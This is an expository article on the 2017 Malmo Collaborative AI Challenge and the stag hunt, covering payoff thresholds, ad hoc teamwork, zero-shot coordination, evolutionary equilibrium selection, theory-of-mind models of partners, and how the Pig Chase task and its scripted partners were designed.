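# The Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge and the stag hunt: how agents learn to cooperate with partners they did not train with

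## The stag hunt and the problem of an unfamiliar partner

The Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge was a 2017 Microsoft Research contest for teams from universities and non-profit research organisations. Each team wrote an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a short two-player game inside the video game Minecraft. The players could corner a pig together for a large prize, or one of them could leave through an exit for a small one. Each team controlled only one player, and Microsoft defined the best agent as the one "who plays best with all other players", so a good entry had to play well with partners its team had not written.

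Microsoft modelled the game on the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). Rousseau supposed that early humans could catch a deer together as long as each man kept to his post, but that if a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it "without scruple" and cared very little that the others lost their prey. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight. In the modern game, a hunter can think as far ahead as he likes, but he may still leave his post for a hare because he cannot be sure that the others will stay at theirs.

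The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought his colleagues had neglected this game. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) proposed it as a focal point for social contract theory and found more examples in David Hume. In one, two men in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, so a man who rows alone wastes his effort. In another, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand hardly can.

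### Payoffs and beliefs

Suppose a share of the stag is worth *s*, a hare is worth a smaller amount *h*, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | *s*, *s* | 0, *h* |
| **Take hare** | *h*, 0 | *h*, *h* |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. A player who switches alone drops from *s* to *h* if both were hunting the stag, and from *h* to nothing if both were taking hares. The rules of the game do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

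What a player should do depends on what she believes about her partner. Let *p* be the chance that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting then pays *s* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which makes *ps* on average, while the hare pays *h* for certain. She should hunt if *ps* > *h*, or

*p* > *h* / *s*.

The safe prize divided by the stag prize is the belief threshold, the least confidence in the partner that makes hunting worthwhile.

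Game theorists compare the two equilibria in two ways, both due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives every player the highest payoff, which in a stag hunt is always the joint hunt. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. The joint hunt is risk-dominant only if the threshold is below one half. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) applies an equivalent test to this game, comparing what a player loses by deviating from each equilibrium. A player who leaves the joint hunt loses *s* − *h*, and a player who leaves the hares loses *h*. The equilibrium with the larger loss is risk-dominant.

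In the version of the game that Katja Hofmann of Microsoft presented in 2017, a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag therefore earns more on average if the partner joins with a probability above 0.2. With a partner who hunts the stag half the time, it earns 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for the hare, so the joint hunt is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The contest kept the same ratio, with 25 points for the pig and 5 for the exit. If the game is treated as a single choice, hunting is still the better option with a partner who helps one time in four.

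Skyrms made a stag worth 4 and a hare worth 3, which raises the threshold to 0.75. Against the coin-tosser, hunting the stag now earns 2 on average and taking a hare earns 3, so taking hares is risk-dominant although both players would prefer the stag. Skyrms thought rational players could still coordinate on the stag, but would need "a measure of trust" to do it. Van Damme and Carlsson gave a more extreme example, a bet in which a player wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both do best if both accept, but each needs to be more than 90% sure that the other will. They believed that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

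The better-known prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt because defecting is the better choice in a single round, whatever a player believes about the partner. In Skyrms's version, a player who cooperates gets 3 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. A player who defects gets 4 and 2 points respectively, one more in each case.

### Learning with a partner

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines it as a probability for each action given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Under this definition, a policy can depend on the partner's behaviour, as in "hunt, unless the partner has just walked towards the exit". The reward is the score the agent receives for what happens. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives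 rewards, and a training algorithm shifts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that game theory describes what a rational outcome would be, while reinforcement learning gives a procedure by which an agent could reach one through experience. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual shortcut of treating the partner as part of the environment is sound only while the partner's policy stays fixed. If the partner is learning too, the environment changes as the partner's policy changes.

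An agent that trains successfully with a fixed partner learns a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. In the stag hunt, this means hunting stag with a stag hunter and taking hares with a hare hunter. Training with one partner therefore gives little evidence of how the agent will do with another.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it can leave an agent unable to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner, because these games often have many equally good solutions and the copies need only agree among themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without consulting and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth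 is worth 0.9. Copies trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Two agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

In cross-play, experimenters train agents separately and then have them play together, which tests how well they cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method.

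### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Researchers have two names for the problem of the unfamiliar partner, each with different assumptions. The older name, ad hoc teamwork, means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal but may not share a language, and they don't know which of the others has a phone or has learned first aid. The paper challenges researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute.

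*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent cannot coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares an objective, though some may have other aims that do not conflict with it. The agent may know something about its teammates. Stone and colleagues even assumed that it knows the set of possible teammates, though not which of them it will meet. They suggested thinking of a good ad hoc player as a toolbox with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for telling the classes apart.

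Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner from the first game. Hu and colleagues asked which training method several firms should all adopt if they build agents separately for the same game and cannot consult each other. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent typically learns about its partner as they play, whereas the pure zero-shot case allows no time to update the policy after training. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, is slightly less strict and allows agents to adapt to each other, but only within the game.

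The more contentious difference is who the partner can be. A zero-shot agent has to work only with partners that were also designed for zero-shot coordination, while an ad hoc agent has to work with any partner. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* treats the broader requirement as a defect of ad hoc teamwork, since many policies that excel in self-play are poorly suited to coordinating with anyone else. That criticism is fair for Hanabi, but the partners Stone and colleagues had in mind included people and old programs that nobody can alter any more, and these are not optimised for working with strangers. The boundary between the two terms is also unsettled. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) uses them almost as synonyms and acknowledges a disagreement over how to formulate zero-shot coordination.

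Mirsky and colleagues draw the line differently, by the rewards. They count zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive identical scores. Theorists call such a game a common-payoff game, and the levers and Hanabi are both examples. The stag hunt is not one, because when one player takes the hare and the other waits for the stag, the first gets *h* and the second gets nothing. An agent in a stag hunt must therefore work out whether its partner means to cooperate as well as how, and success at Hanabi is evidence only that it can work out how.

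### Scoring an agent with strangers

The standard test uses held-out partners, which are partners absent from training. Write *U*(π, *k*) for the average score of policy π with partner *k*. For *n* equally likely partners, the agent's average partner score is

(1/*n*) × [*U*(π, 1) + *U*(π, 2) + … + *U*(π, *n*)].

If some partners are more likely than others, the experimenter weights each partner's score by that partner's likelihood. The worst-case partner score is the lowest of the *n* scores. Villin and colleagues prefer this measure when a score below some level would be intolerable, as in surgery. They also look at the agent's largest regret across partners, where regret is the gap between the best possible score with a partner and the agent's score with that partner.

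An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. It uses Skyrms's payoffs, but the hunters catch the stag only if both stand at the same post, north or south. Each pair plays ten rounds. The agent North always hunts stag from the north post, South always hunts stag from the south post, and Hare always takes hares. Copycat takes a hare in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. The cross-play table shows the row agent's average score per round, with self-play scores in bold on the diagonal.

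| | with North | with South | with Hare | with Copycat | Average with others | Worst with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | **4.0** | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| South | 0 | **4.0** | 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Hare | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Copycat | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.6 | 3.0 |

North and South perform best in self-play but worst with other agents. Copycat performs best with other agents, but two Copycats never catch a stag because each sees the other take only hares throughout the match.

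*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a similar result in simulation, where agents learned to play a stag hunt that unfolds over time. Agents that settled on the stag earned team returns near 60 in self-play, against about 20 for those that settled on hares. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

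The worst-case score is the same for Hare and Copycat, because no agent can score more than 3 with a partner that only takes hares. Their regret differs, since Hare gives up 1 point a round when paired with North and Copycat gives up 0.1. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, accounts for weak partners by dividing the agent's score by the score of a best response to the same partner, so 3 points with Hare is a perfect result. That best-response score is usually estimated through training, however, and *JaxAHT* found that training from scratch often gives too low an estimate, which would inflate the tested agent's result.

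All of these figures depend on the pool of partners. If about 97% or more of the pool hunted from the north post and the rest took hares, North would have a higher average than Copycat. The pool may also leave out some kinds of partner, which changing the proportions can't fix. Under Stone and colleagues' procedure, the agent knows which partners are possible, while Villin and colleagues keep the test partners hidden until training is over. The first tests whether an agent can recognise one of a few known kinds of partner, and the second tests whether it can work with a kind it has never met. Copycat does well with North, South and Hare, but if a partner hunts from the north post in odd rounds and the south post in even ones, Copycat goes to the wrong post every round after its opening hare. With this partner, Copycat averages 0.3 points a round, while North averages 2 and Hare averages 3.

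## Theory: what decides whether players hunt together

The belief threshold determines what a player should do given her belief about her partner, but it doesn't explain where that belief comes from or whether two players' beliefs will ever match. Some theorists study these questions in large populations whose members gradually move towards strategies that have done well. Others study a single player who tries to infer her partner's intentions from its moves.

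### Where a population starts

Imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs, round after round. If a share *x* of them hunt the stag, stag hunters earn *xs* on average and hare hunters earn *h*, so *x* takes the place of the belief *p*. Suppose that each group grows in proportion to its earnings, perhaps because successful players attract imitators. The odds of meeting a stag hunter, *x* / (1 − *x*), then change each round by a simple rule:

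new odds = old odds × *x* / (*h* / *s*).

The multiplier is the current share of stag hunters divided by the belief threshold. With Skyrms's payoffs, the threshold is 0.75, so an evenly split population's odds fall from 1 to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, and 40% hunt the stag in the next round. The next multiplier is smaller, so the decline speeds up. The table shows the results of this rule from several starting points, for the contest's threshold and for Skyrms's.

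| Threshold | Hunting stag at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 11.7% | 2.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 29.4% | 53.8% | 92.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 71.4% | 97.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 40.0% | 11.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 81.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% | 93.9% |

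A population ends up hunting stags if it starts above the threshold and taking hares if it starts below. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. The stag's basin covers four fifths of the range when the threshold is 0.2 and a quarter when it is 0.75. Other rules that move the population towards the action with the higher payoff change the speed but not the threshold.

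In a Tanner lecture, Skyrms pointed out that under any reasonable dynamics of this kind, defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma wherever the population starts, while in the stag hunt the outcome depends on the initial mix of stag and hare hunters. In his 2001 address, he asked how a population of hare hunters could move to hunting stag under these dynamics. He answered that it can't, because hunting hare earns the highest payoff when nearly everyone else does the same.

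### Rare mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which players mostly shift towards the more successful action but occasionally do something else, by mistake or as an experiment. Given enough time, these random deviations lead the population to visit both equilibria. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as deviations become vanishingly rare.

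The stable equilibrium is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. In a population of 100 with a threshold of 0.75, about 75 hare hunters must switch to the stag by mistake at the same time before hunting it pays, whereas about 25 stag hunters switching to hares are enough to undo the joint hunt. Halving the rate of mistakes makes 25 simultaneous mistakes about 34 million times rarer, and 75 about 4 × 10²² times rarer. As mistakes become rarer, escapes from hare hunting therefore decline much faster than escapes from stag hunting, and the population ends up hunting hares almost all the time. With a threshold of 0.2, about 20 mistakes are enough to leave hare hunting and about 80 are needed to leave stag hunting, so the population ends up hunting the stag almost all the time. In both cases the stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. Peyton Young, who developed a similar method, reached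 the same conclusion for games of this kind.

The "long run" in this result can be very long. If each player errs once in a hundred rounds, the chance that 25 or more out of 100 players err in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷. A population that has settled on hunting stag would therefore keep doing so for any practical length of time, even though hunting hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

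The conclusion also depends on what kind of mistakes players make. Suppose that hare hunters experiment with a small probability ε, and stag hunters, who have less to gain, with probability ε⁴. Leaving the hares still takes 75 experiments, which has a probability of order ε⁷⁵, but the 25 experiments needed to leave the stag now have a probability of order ε¹⁰⁰. The joint hunt therefore becomes the stable outcome at a threshold of 0.75. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves a related result for games that unfold over time. In these games, learning favours the equilibria where the highest exploration rate among the players is as low as possible. If players explore less the better they are doing, this criterion would favour the joint hunt, though exploration rules that differ between players can favour other outcomes.

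Players' tolerance for risk also affects which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when the best (payoff-dominant) equilibrium differs from the safe (risk-dominant) one, there is a critical level of risk tolerance above which only the best equilibrium is stochastically stable and below which only the safe one is. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) recounts earlier results in which simple learners that adjust only to their own rewards, without modeling the population, may also settle on the risk-dominant outcome of a stag hunt.

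### Neighbours, signals and chosen partners

People rarely meet partners at random from a large population. Skyrms discussed a model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which players stand in a circle and play only with their neighbours. Ellison found that the population still spends most of its time hunting hares, but reaches that state much sooner than it does with random matching.

Suppose 100 players stand in a circle, each with two neighbours and a threshold of 0.75, and each plays the best reply to the neighbours' last moves. If two adjacent stag hunters take hares by mistake, each has only one neighbour still hunting stag. That is too few to justify hunting, so both stay with hares. The players on either side of the pair also have only one neighbour hunting stag, so they switch to hares too. Hare hunting spreads by two players a round and fills the circle in 49 rounds. If each player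 makes a mistake one time in a hundred, such a pair appears about once every hundred rounds, so the switch doesn't require 25 simultaneous errors. At a threshold of 0.2, one neighbour hunting stag is enough to justify hunting, so two adjacent stag hunters convert a circle of hare hunters.

A different network can change which equilibrium the players reach, as well as how quickly they reach it. In one of Skyrms's examples, a central player, the Huntsman, plays with everyone else and revises his choice much less often than they do. If he switches by chance, whether to stag or to hare, the others will probably follow within two rounds. The population then spends about half its time at each equilibrium.

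Skyrms and Robin Pemantle let players learn whom to play with. Stag hunters learned to choose each other, which left hare hunters to play among themselves. If players learn whom to play with quickly and occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag. If players instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never play each other. The random-pairing results are more relevant to a contest in which agents are assigned their partners.

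Signals can also move a population from hunting hares to hunting stag. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms considers signals that do not themselves affect payoffs, which theorists sometimes dismiss in games where players' interests are not identical. Suppose everyone hunts hares and nobody waves. A few newcomers wave, hunt stag with anyone who waves back, and hunt hares with everyone else. They earn *h* with the natives, as the natives do, and *s* with each other, so they do better on average however few they are. A cheat who waves and then hunts hares still earns only *h*. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheat would profit and the signal would soon become useless. The newcomers lose their advantage if the natives already wave for other reasons, and waving does not help with a stranger who uses a different signal.

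### Working out what the partner is doing

Players in these models respond to averages, but a player with a single partner can instead watch where that partner goes. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) built a stag hunt around this possibility, and Microsoft cited it as the model for the contest.

In their first version, two hunters move along a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at position 4 and a stag at position 12. Either hunter can catch the rabbit alone, but the stag pays only if both are at or near its position. The hunters take turns and can move only to a neighbouring position. Each judges a situation by its value:

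value = reward now + expected value after the next move.

A hunter usually moves towards higher value but not always. The probability of a permitted move rises exponentially with the value it leads to.

The value of a position depends on where the partner will go, and the partner faces the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues addressed this with a hierarchy of policies. A first-order player assumes that the partner wanders without a goal. A second-order player optimises its moves for a first-order partner, a third-order player for a second-order partner, and so on. In the simulation, two low-order players went for the rabbit, while two high-order players converged on the stag.

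Reasoning at a higher order makes no difference in a stag hunt with a single choice. The best reply to a partner who chooses at random is the risk-dominant action, and the best reply to that action is the same action, so the choice stays the same at every higher order. On a map, the partner's position also matters. Even a first-order player values the stag if the partner happens to be close to it, so a second-order player has reason to count on a partner who is already nearby. In the version that Yoshida and colleagues later gave to people, the highest-order players set out for the stag even when the partner was far away.

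*Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (2021) studied the same ladder with players who distort gains and probabilities the way people tend to. There too, the stag became more attractive at each order. The paper attributes this to reasoning combined with risk sensitivity, and argues that players in the classical set-up could not reach the same result without some additional mechanism. The ladder's benefit therefore seems to depend on the details of the game and on how players value risk.

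A player who wants to play one order higher than her partner has to know the partner's order. In the model, she starts with a probability for each order. After every move, she multiplies each probability by the chance that a partner of that order would have made the move, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooperative partner steps towards the stag 80% of the time and a selfish one 40%. If the player starts undecided, one step towards the stag raises her probability that the partner is cooperative to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. She then assumes that the most probable order is the true one and plays one order higher.

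If both players did this without limit, their orders would rise forever. Yoshida and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the order each player thinks her partner could have. A player with a ceiling of 3 cannot represent a partner above order 3, so she never plays above order 4.

A move reveals nothing about a partner if every kind of partner would make it. The simulated hunters started at position 1, where the rabbit and the stag lie in the same direction, and with fixed policies it took about 60 moves to identify the partner's order. In another simulation, the players adjusted to each other, with their orders capped at 4 and 3, and the more sophisticated player had worked out the other's limit after about 20 moves.

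### The test with human players

Yoshida and colleagues then tested whether people play this way. Six volunteers hunted in a two-dimensional maze with one stag, which ran away, and two rabbits, which stayed put. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it. To catch the stag, both hunters had to stand next to it, and each then got 20 points. Volunteers started each round with 15 points and lost one with each move. The round ended with a catch or after a limit that varied between 10 and 20 moves. At the end, volunteers received money for their points.

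The second hunter was a computer that followed one of two fixed policies. Agent A, of order 1, went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag. Agent B, of order 5, chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Each volunteer played 40 rounds in blocks of ten, and the two agents alternated between blocks. Only four of the 240 rounds ran out of time.

Hunting the stag required more confidence in the partner here than in the contest. A volunteer who caught a rabbit on the fifth move finished with 20 points, and the computer got 10. If they caught the stag together on the eighth move, each finished with 27. Suppose a volunteer was choosing between these two outcomes and expected the computer to take the rabbit on the fifth move if it did not help. The volunteer would need to be about 59% sure of the computer's help to choose the stag, compared with 20% under the contest's payoff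 matrix.

The researchers pooled all the volunteers' moves and compared 16 explanations for them. Eight assumed the volunteers played at a fixed order, from 1 to 8. The other eight assumed the volunteers inferred the computer's order as they played, with a ceiling from 1 to 8. The inference models fitted better as a group, and the best of them had a ceiling of 5. In the paper's detailed example, the volunteer identified both agents correctly and played one order above each.

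This is good evidence that the volunteers adjusted to their partner, because players with a fixed level of generosity would not have produced the same pattern. Yoshida and colleagues show that players who value their partner's rewards but don't reason about other players can behave exactly like sophisticated selfish players. However, the generous players don't change their policy from one partner to the next.

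The estimated ceiling of 5 deserves less weight. No computer agent played above order 5, so nobody had a reason to consider higher orders, and estimates from one-shot games are usually one to three steps of reasoning, though defined somewhat differently. All 16 models also came from the same family. A cruder rule, such as "go for the stag if the other hunter is heading there", might have fitted the volunteers' choices as well, but the comparison did not include one. The volunteers also met only two kinds of partner, repeatedly, so the experiment tested whether they could tell those two apart, not how they would handle a third.

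### No policy is best with everyone

A player does best to hunt stag with a partner who hunts stag and hare with a partner who hunts hare. Before the first move, she has no evidence about which kind of partner she has, so either choice would be a mistake with one of the two kinds.

If the partner never changes, this may waste only one round. One response is the toolbox that Stone and colleagues suggested. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) looks for the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. In the two-post hunt from the previous section, three policies (hunt north, hunt south and take hares) would cover every partner that always repeats one action. The set can be small even when the number of possible partners is infinite. Training the agent to choose among its policies still requires a pool of practice partners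 and, as Villin and colleagues point out, an assumption about how common each kind of partner is, which researchers often neglect.

Partners that react to the player's behaviour are harder to cooperate with, because a wrong first move can have lasting effects. Suppose one partner hunts from the north post as long as the player does, but takes hares for the rest of the match if she ever fails to turn up there. Another does the same at the south post. With Skyrms's payoffs, a player who guesses the right post earns 40 points in ten rounds. One who guesses wrong earns nothing in the first round and at most 27 in the other nine. Each partner would have cooperated with a player who always went to its post, but no policy can ensure cooperation with both. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove more generally that any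 learning algorithm for repeated games will fail to cooperate reliably with some adaptive partners, even though each of them would cooperate with some unchanging strategy.

Such partners are arguably too unforgiving. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, replaced them with more reasonable ones. Over a match, each partner earns almost as much as it would have earned by repeating the best single action against the same moves by the other player. Any two members of the partner group also do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. In a plain stag hunt, if a player hunts from the same post every round, joining her is the best single action. The first property therefore means that, in a long enough match, her partner must eventually join her most of the time.

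Loftin and colleagues prove that, for games in general, where players may not know each other's payoffs, the two properties together are not enough for cooperation without preparation. The members of a group may open with an arbitrary sequence of moves as a handshake, and fall back on a cautious policy with anyone who gets it wrong. An outsider can learn the handshake by watching members play each other. She only needs to imitate a member until a good pattern of play is established and then commit to it, since a reasonable partner will stay with the pattern or move to something better. Learning to imitate whole matches would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the match.

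### When the true partner is not on the list

The usual way to handle an unfamiliar partner is to list possible partner types and update a probability for each, as Yoshida and colleagues did with orders and the contest entry HogRider did with its own types. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that a player's predictions of her partner's moves eventually become correct if the partner has one fixed type, that type is on the list, and she gives every listed type a nonzero initial probability.

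Even then, she may do worse than she could have. Albrecht and colleagues simulated 78 two-player games in which the agent's list of ten types always included its partner's true type. The agent often identified that type within three to five rounds. But the probabilities it initially assigned to the types still affected its long-run payoffs, because they influenced its first moves, and the partner had already reacted to those.

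If the partner's true type is missing from the list, the probabilities can be badly misleading, because they only compare the listed types with each other. Suppose the game has Skyrms's payoffs and the list has two types, Steady, which hunts the stag 95% of the time, and Idle, which hunts it 10% of the time. The real partner hunts it at random 60% of the time. If the partner hunts the stag in 12 of the first 20 rounds, a player who initially thought the two types equally likely will be 98% sure that it is Steady. She will keep hunting the stag and earn an average of 2.4 points a round, when hunting hares would earn her 3. More rounds will usually make her more confident, because Idle fits the partner's behavior even worse than Steady does.

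An agent can succeed even if its list of possible partners is wrong. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent must match the actions of a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's list contains one partner who always goes right and one who repeats left, right, right. Neither is the real partner, but both go right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by the second move at the latest. If the list contains only a partner who alternates in the opposite order, the agent picks the wrong side every time and keeps predicting success.

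Albrecht and colleagues propose testing each type against the evidence as well as against its rivals. Their algorithm simulates what a partner of the supposed type would have done in the same situations and measures how unusual the real partner's moves are. A Steady partner would fail to hunt eight or more times in 20 rounds only about three times in a million, so the player has good reason to reject that type despite her 98% confidence in it. She could then try other types or take hares, the safe choice. She could also add to her list a learner that builds its own model of the partner. In this case, a simple count of past moves would settle on a hunting rate near 60%, which favors taking hares. But counting takes time, and if the partner never forgives a wrong first move, the match may already be lost by then.

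Some quantities therefore have to be measured because neither theory nor the payoff matrix supplies them: how quickly real partners reveal their strategies, how often they use one the designer didn't list, and how much a pair loses in the meantime. In the contest, whether an agent should hunt the pig depended mainly on how its partner behaved and how well the agent could read that behaviour in a short game.

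## How the Malmo challenge was designed and scored

Microsoft ran the contest on Project Malmo, its open-source platform for AI experiments inside Minecraft. A researcher lays out a task in the game world, decides what the agent observes and what earns it points, and connects the agent's program to the game. Microsoft Research's *Designing Tasks for the Future of AI*, the programme of a workshop held later in 2017, describes the platform as a place to compare promising approaches easily and systematically. Every team in the contest worked on the same small task, Pig Chase. Microsoft put the task and sample code in a public repository, and teams had from 14 March to 22 May 2017 to write and train an agent.

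### The rules of Pig Chase

Two players and a pig share a pen on a 9 by 9 grid. The fullest account of the game is *HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018), by a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who entered an agent of the same name. By their count, a player can stand on 21 squares, a five-by-five area minus four blocks. The pen has one exit on the left and another on the right.

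The players alternate. In each step, a player moves forward, turns left or turns right, and loses one point. Reaching the square directly behind therefore takes three steps, two to turn around and one to move forward.

The players catch the pig when every square beside it holds a block or a player. The table shows the prizes before deductions for each player's steps.

| How the game ends | Player's prize | Partner's prize |
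|---|---|---|
| The pig is trapped | 25 | 25 |
| The player reaches an exit first | 5 | 0 |
| The partner reaches an exit first | 0 | 5 |
| 25 steps or about 100 seconds run out | 0 | 0 |

Taking the exit in Pig Chase is slightly riskier than hunting the hare in a textbook stag hunt. In the payoff matrix that Hofmann (2018) used to present the game in *MARLO AI summer school*, two players who both run for the exit each collect the small prize. In Pig Chase only the faster one does, so a player who gives up on the pig may get nothing.

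An agent could observe the game through a first-person view or a symbolic view. The first-person view is the picture a human player would see, which leaves out anything behind the agent. The symbolic view is a map from above that shows the position and direction of both players and the position of the pig. Hofmann thought the first-person view was a natural route to agents that generalise, but noted that it hides part of the game and some of what the other player does. *Learning to Maximize Return in a Stag Hunt Collaborative Scenario*, by Nica, Berariu and colleagues, describes Village People, an entry that used the map. The team was interested in whether an agent could learn to predict its partner's intentions, and with the map the agent didn't also have to learn to interpret images.

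### What entrants had to discover

Microsoft did not publish how the pig moves, so Xiong and colleagues inferred it by recording the pig's position after each of 10,000 steps by their agent. The pig does not take turns and can cover several squares while a player takes one step. It is about equally likely to go in any direction, and the longer the player waits, the more likely it is to have moved. Waiting does not lower the score, because the game deducts points for steps and not for time. A player could therefore stand still until the pig moved somewhere more convenient, within the limit of about 100 seconds. Pausing for three seconds before each of 25 steps would take 75 seconds.

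Whether the pig can be caught depends on how many open squares are beside it. Two players can block at most two squares, so they cannot trap a pig with three or more. Catching it takes both players if two squares are open, but only one player if one is open. *HogRider* gives the example of a pig that has moved into an exit, which has only one grass square next to it. A player who steps onto that square catches the pig alone, and both players receive 25 points. Unlike in the stag hunt, a lone hunter could therefore occasionally win the top prize.

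The third surprise was that the Minecraft simulator misreported the partner's move about a quarter of the time. Xiong and colleagues discovered this only when their agent was nearly finished. A team that trusted the reports would have drawn firm conclusions about its partner from moves the partner never made.

Entrants also had to deal with a game that had many possible situations, despite its small size on screen, and ran slowly. The players' positions and directions, the pig's position and the number of steps taken combine into 4,057,200 possible situations. One game usually took several seconds, and at five seconds each, 100,000 games would take nearly six days. Hofmann acknowledged that playing out the hunt move by move multiplies the possibilities, but she considered the moves valuable because they give an agent evidence about the other player that a single simultaneous choice would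 not.

### The stated aim and the actual partners

Under the contest rules in Microsoft Research's *The Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* (2017), teams were to build agents that would score highly with "a range of artificial or human players". Roach (2017) announced the contest in *Microsoft challenge* and likewise promised "randomly assigned players". In its repository instructions, Microsoft asked for an agent that could work with "any collaborator". *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), a study of people playing a simplified Pig Chase with an AI agent, still describes the contest as a search for agents that collaborate with anyone.

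Microsoft supplied a partner that ran one of two short scripts. According to Xiong and colleagues, the game picked a script at the start of each round and kept it for the whole round. With probability 0.75 it picked Focused, which used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest path to the pig and then followed it. With probability 0.25 it picked Random, which stepped forward, turned left or turned right with equal probability. Nica and colleagues give the probabilities as 0.7 and 0.3, a difference too small to affect the argument here.

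Neither script responds to the player. The Focused partner follows the pig however the player has behaved, and never leaves because the player seems unreliable. The Random partner may end the game by reaching an exit, but it does so by chance, not because the exit is safer. Pig Chase had no equivalent of the computer player that usually went for a rabbit in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment.

This removed the central difficulty of the stag hunt, because the partner had no choice to make. A random draw had already determined whether Microsoft's program would help, and the agent only had to find out the result. The belief *p* from the payoff matrix was about that draw. The agent did not have to select an equilibrium or build trust, and it had no reason to signal an intention to cooperate. Because both scripts were fixed, an agent could safely treat its partner as part of the environment, which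 is how Nica and colleagues described their approach.

Microsoft Research introduced the contest with three questions: how an agent can recognise what someone is trying to do, how it can learn which behaviour helps towards a common goal, and how it can coordinate or communicate with another agent to agree on a strategy. Pig Chase tested a narrow version of the first question, with two possible answers. It also tested whether an agent could be helpful, since trapping the pig usually meant taking the square that the Focused partner had left open. It could not test agreement on a strategy, because the players could not send messages and the scripted partners could not agree to anything.

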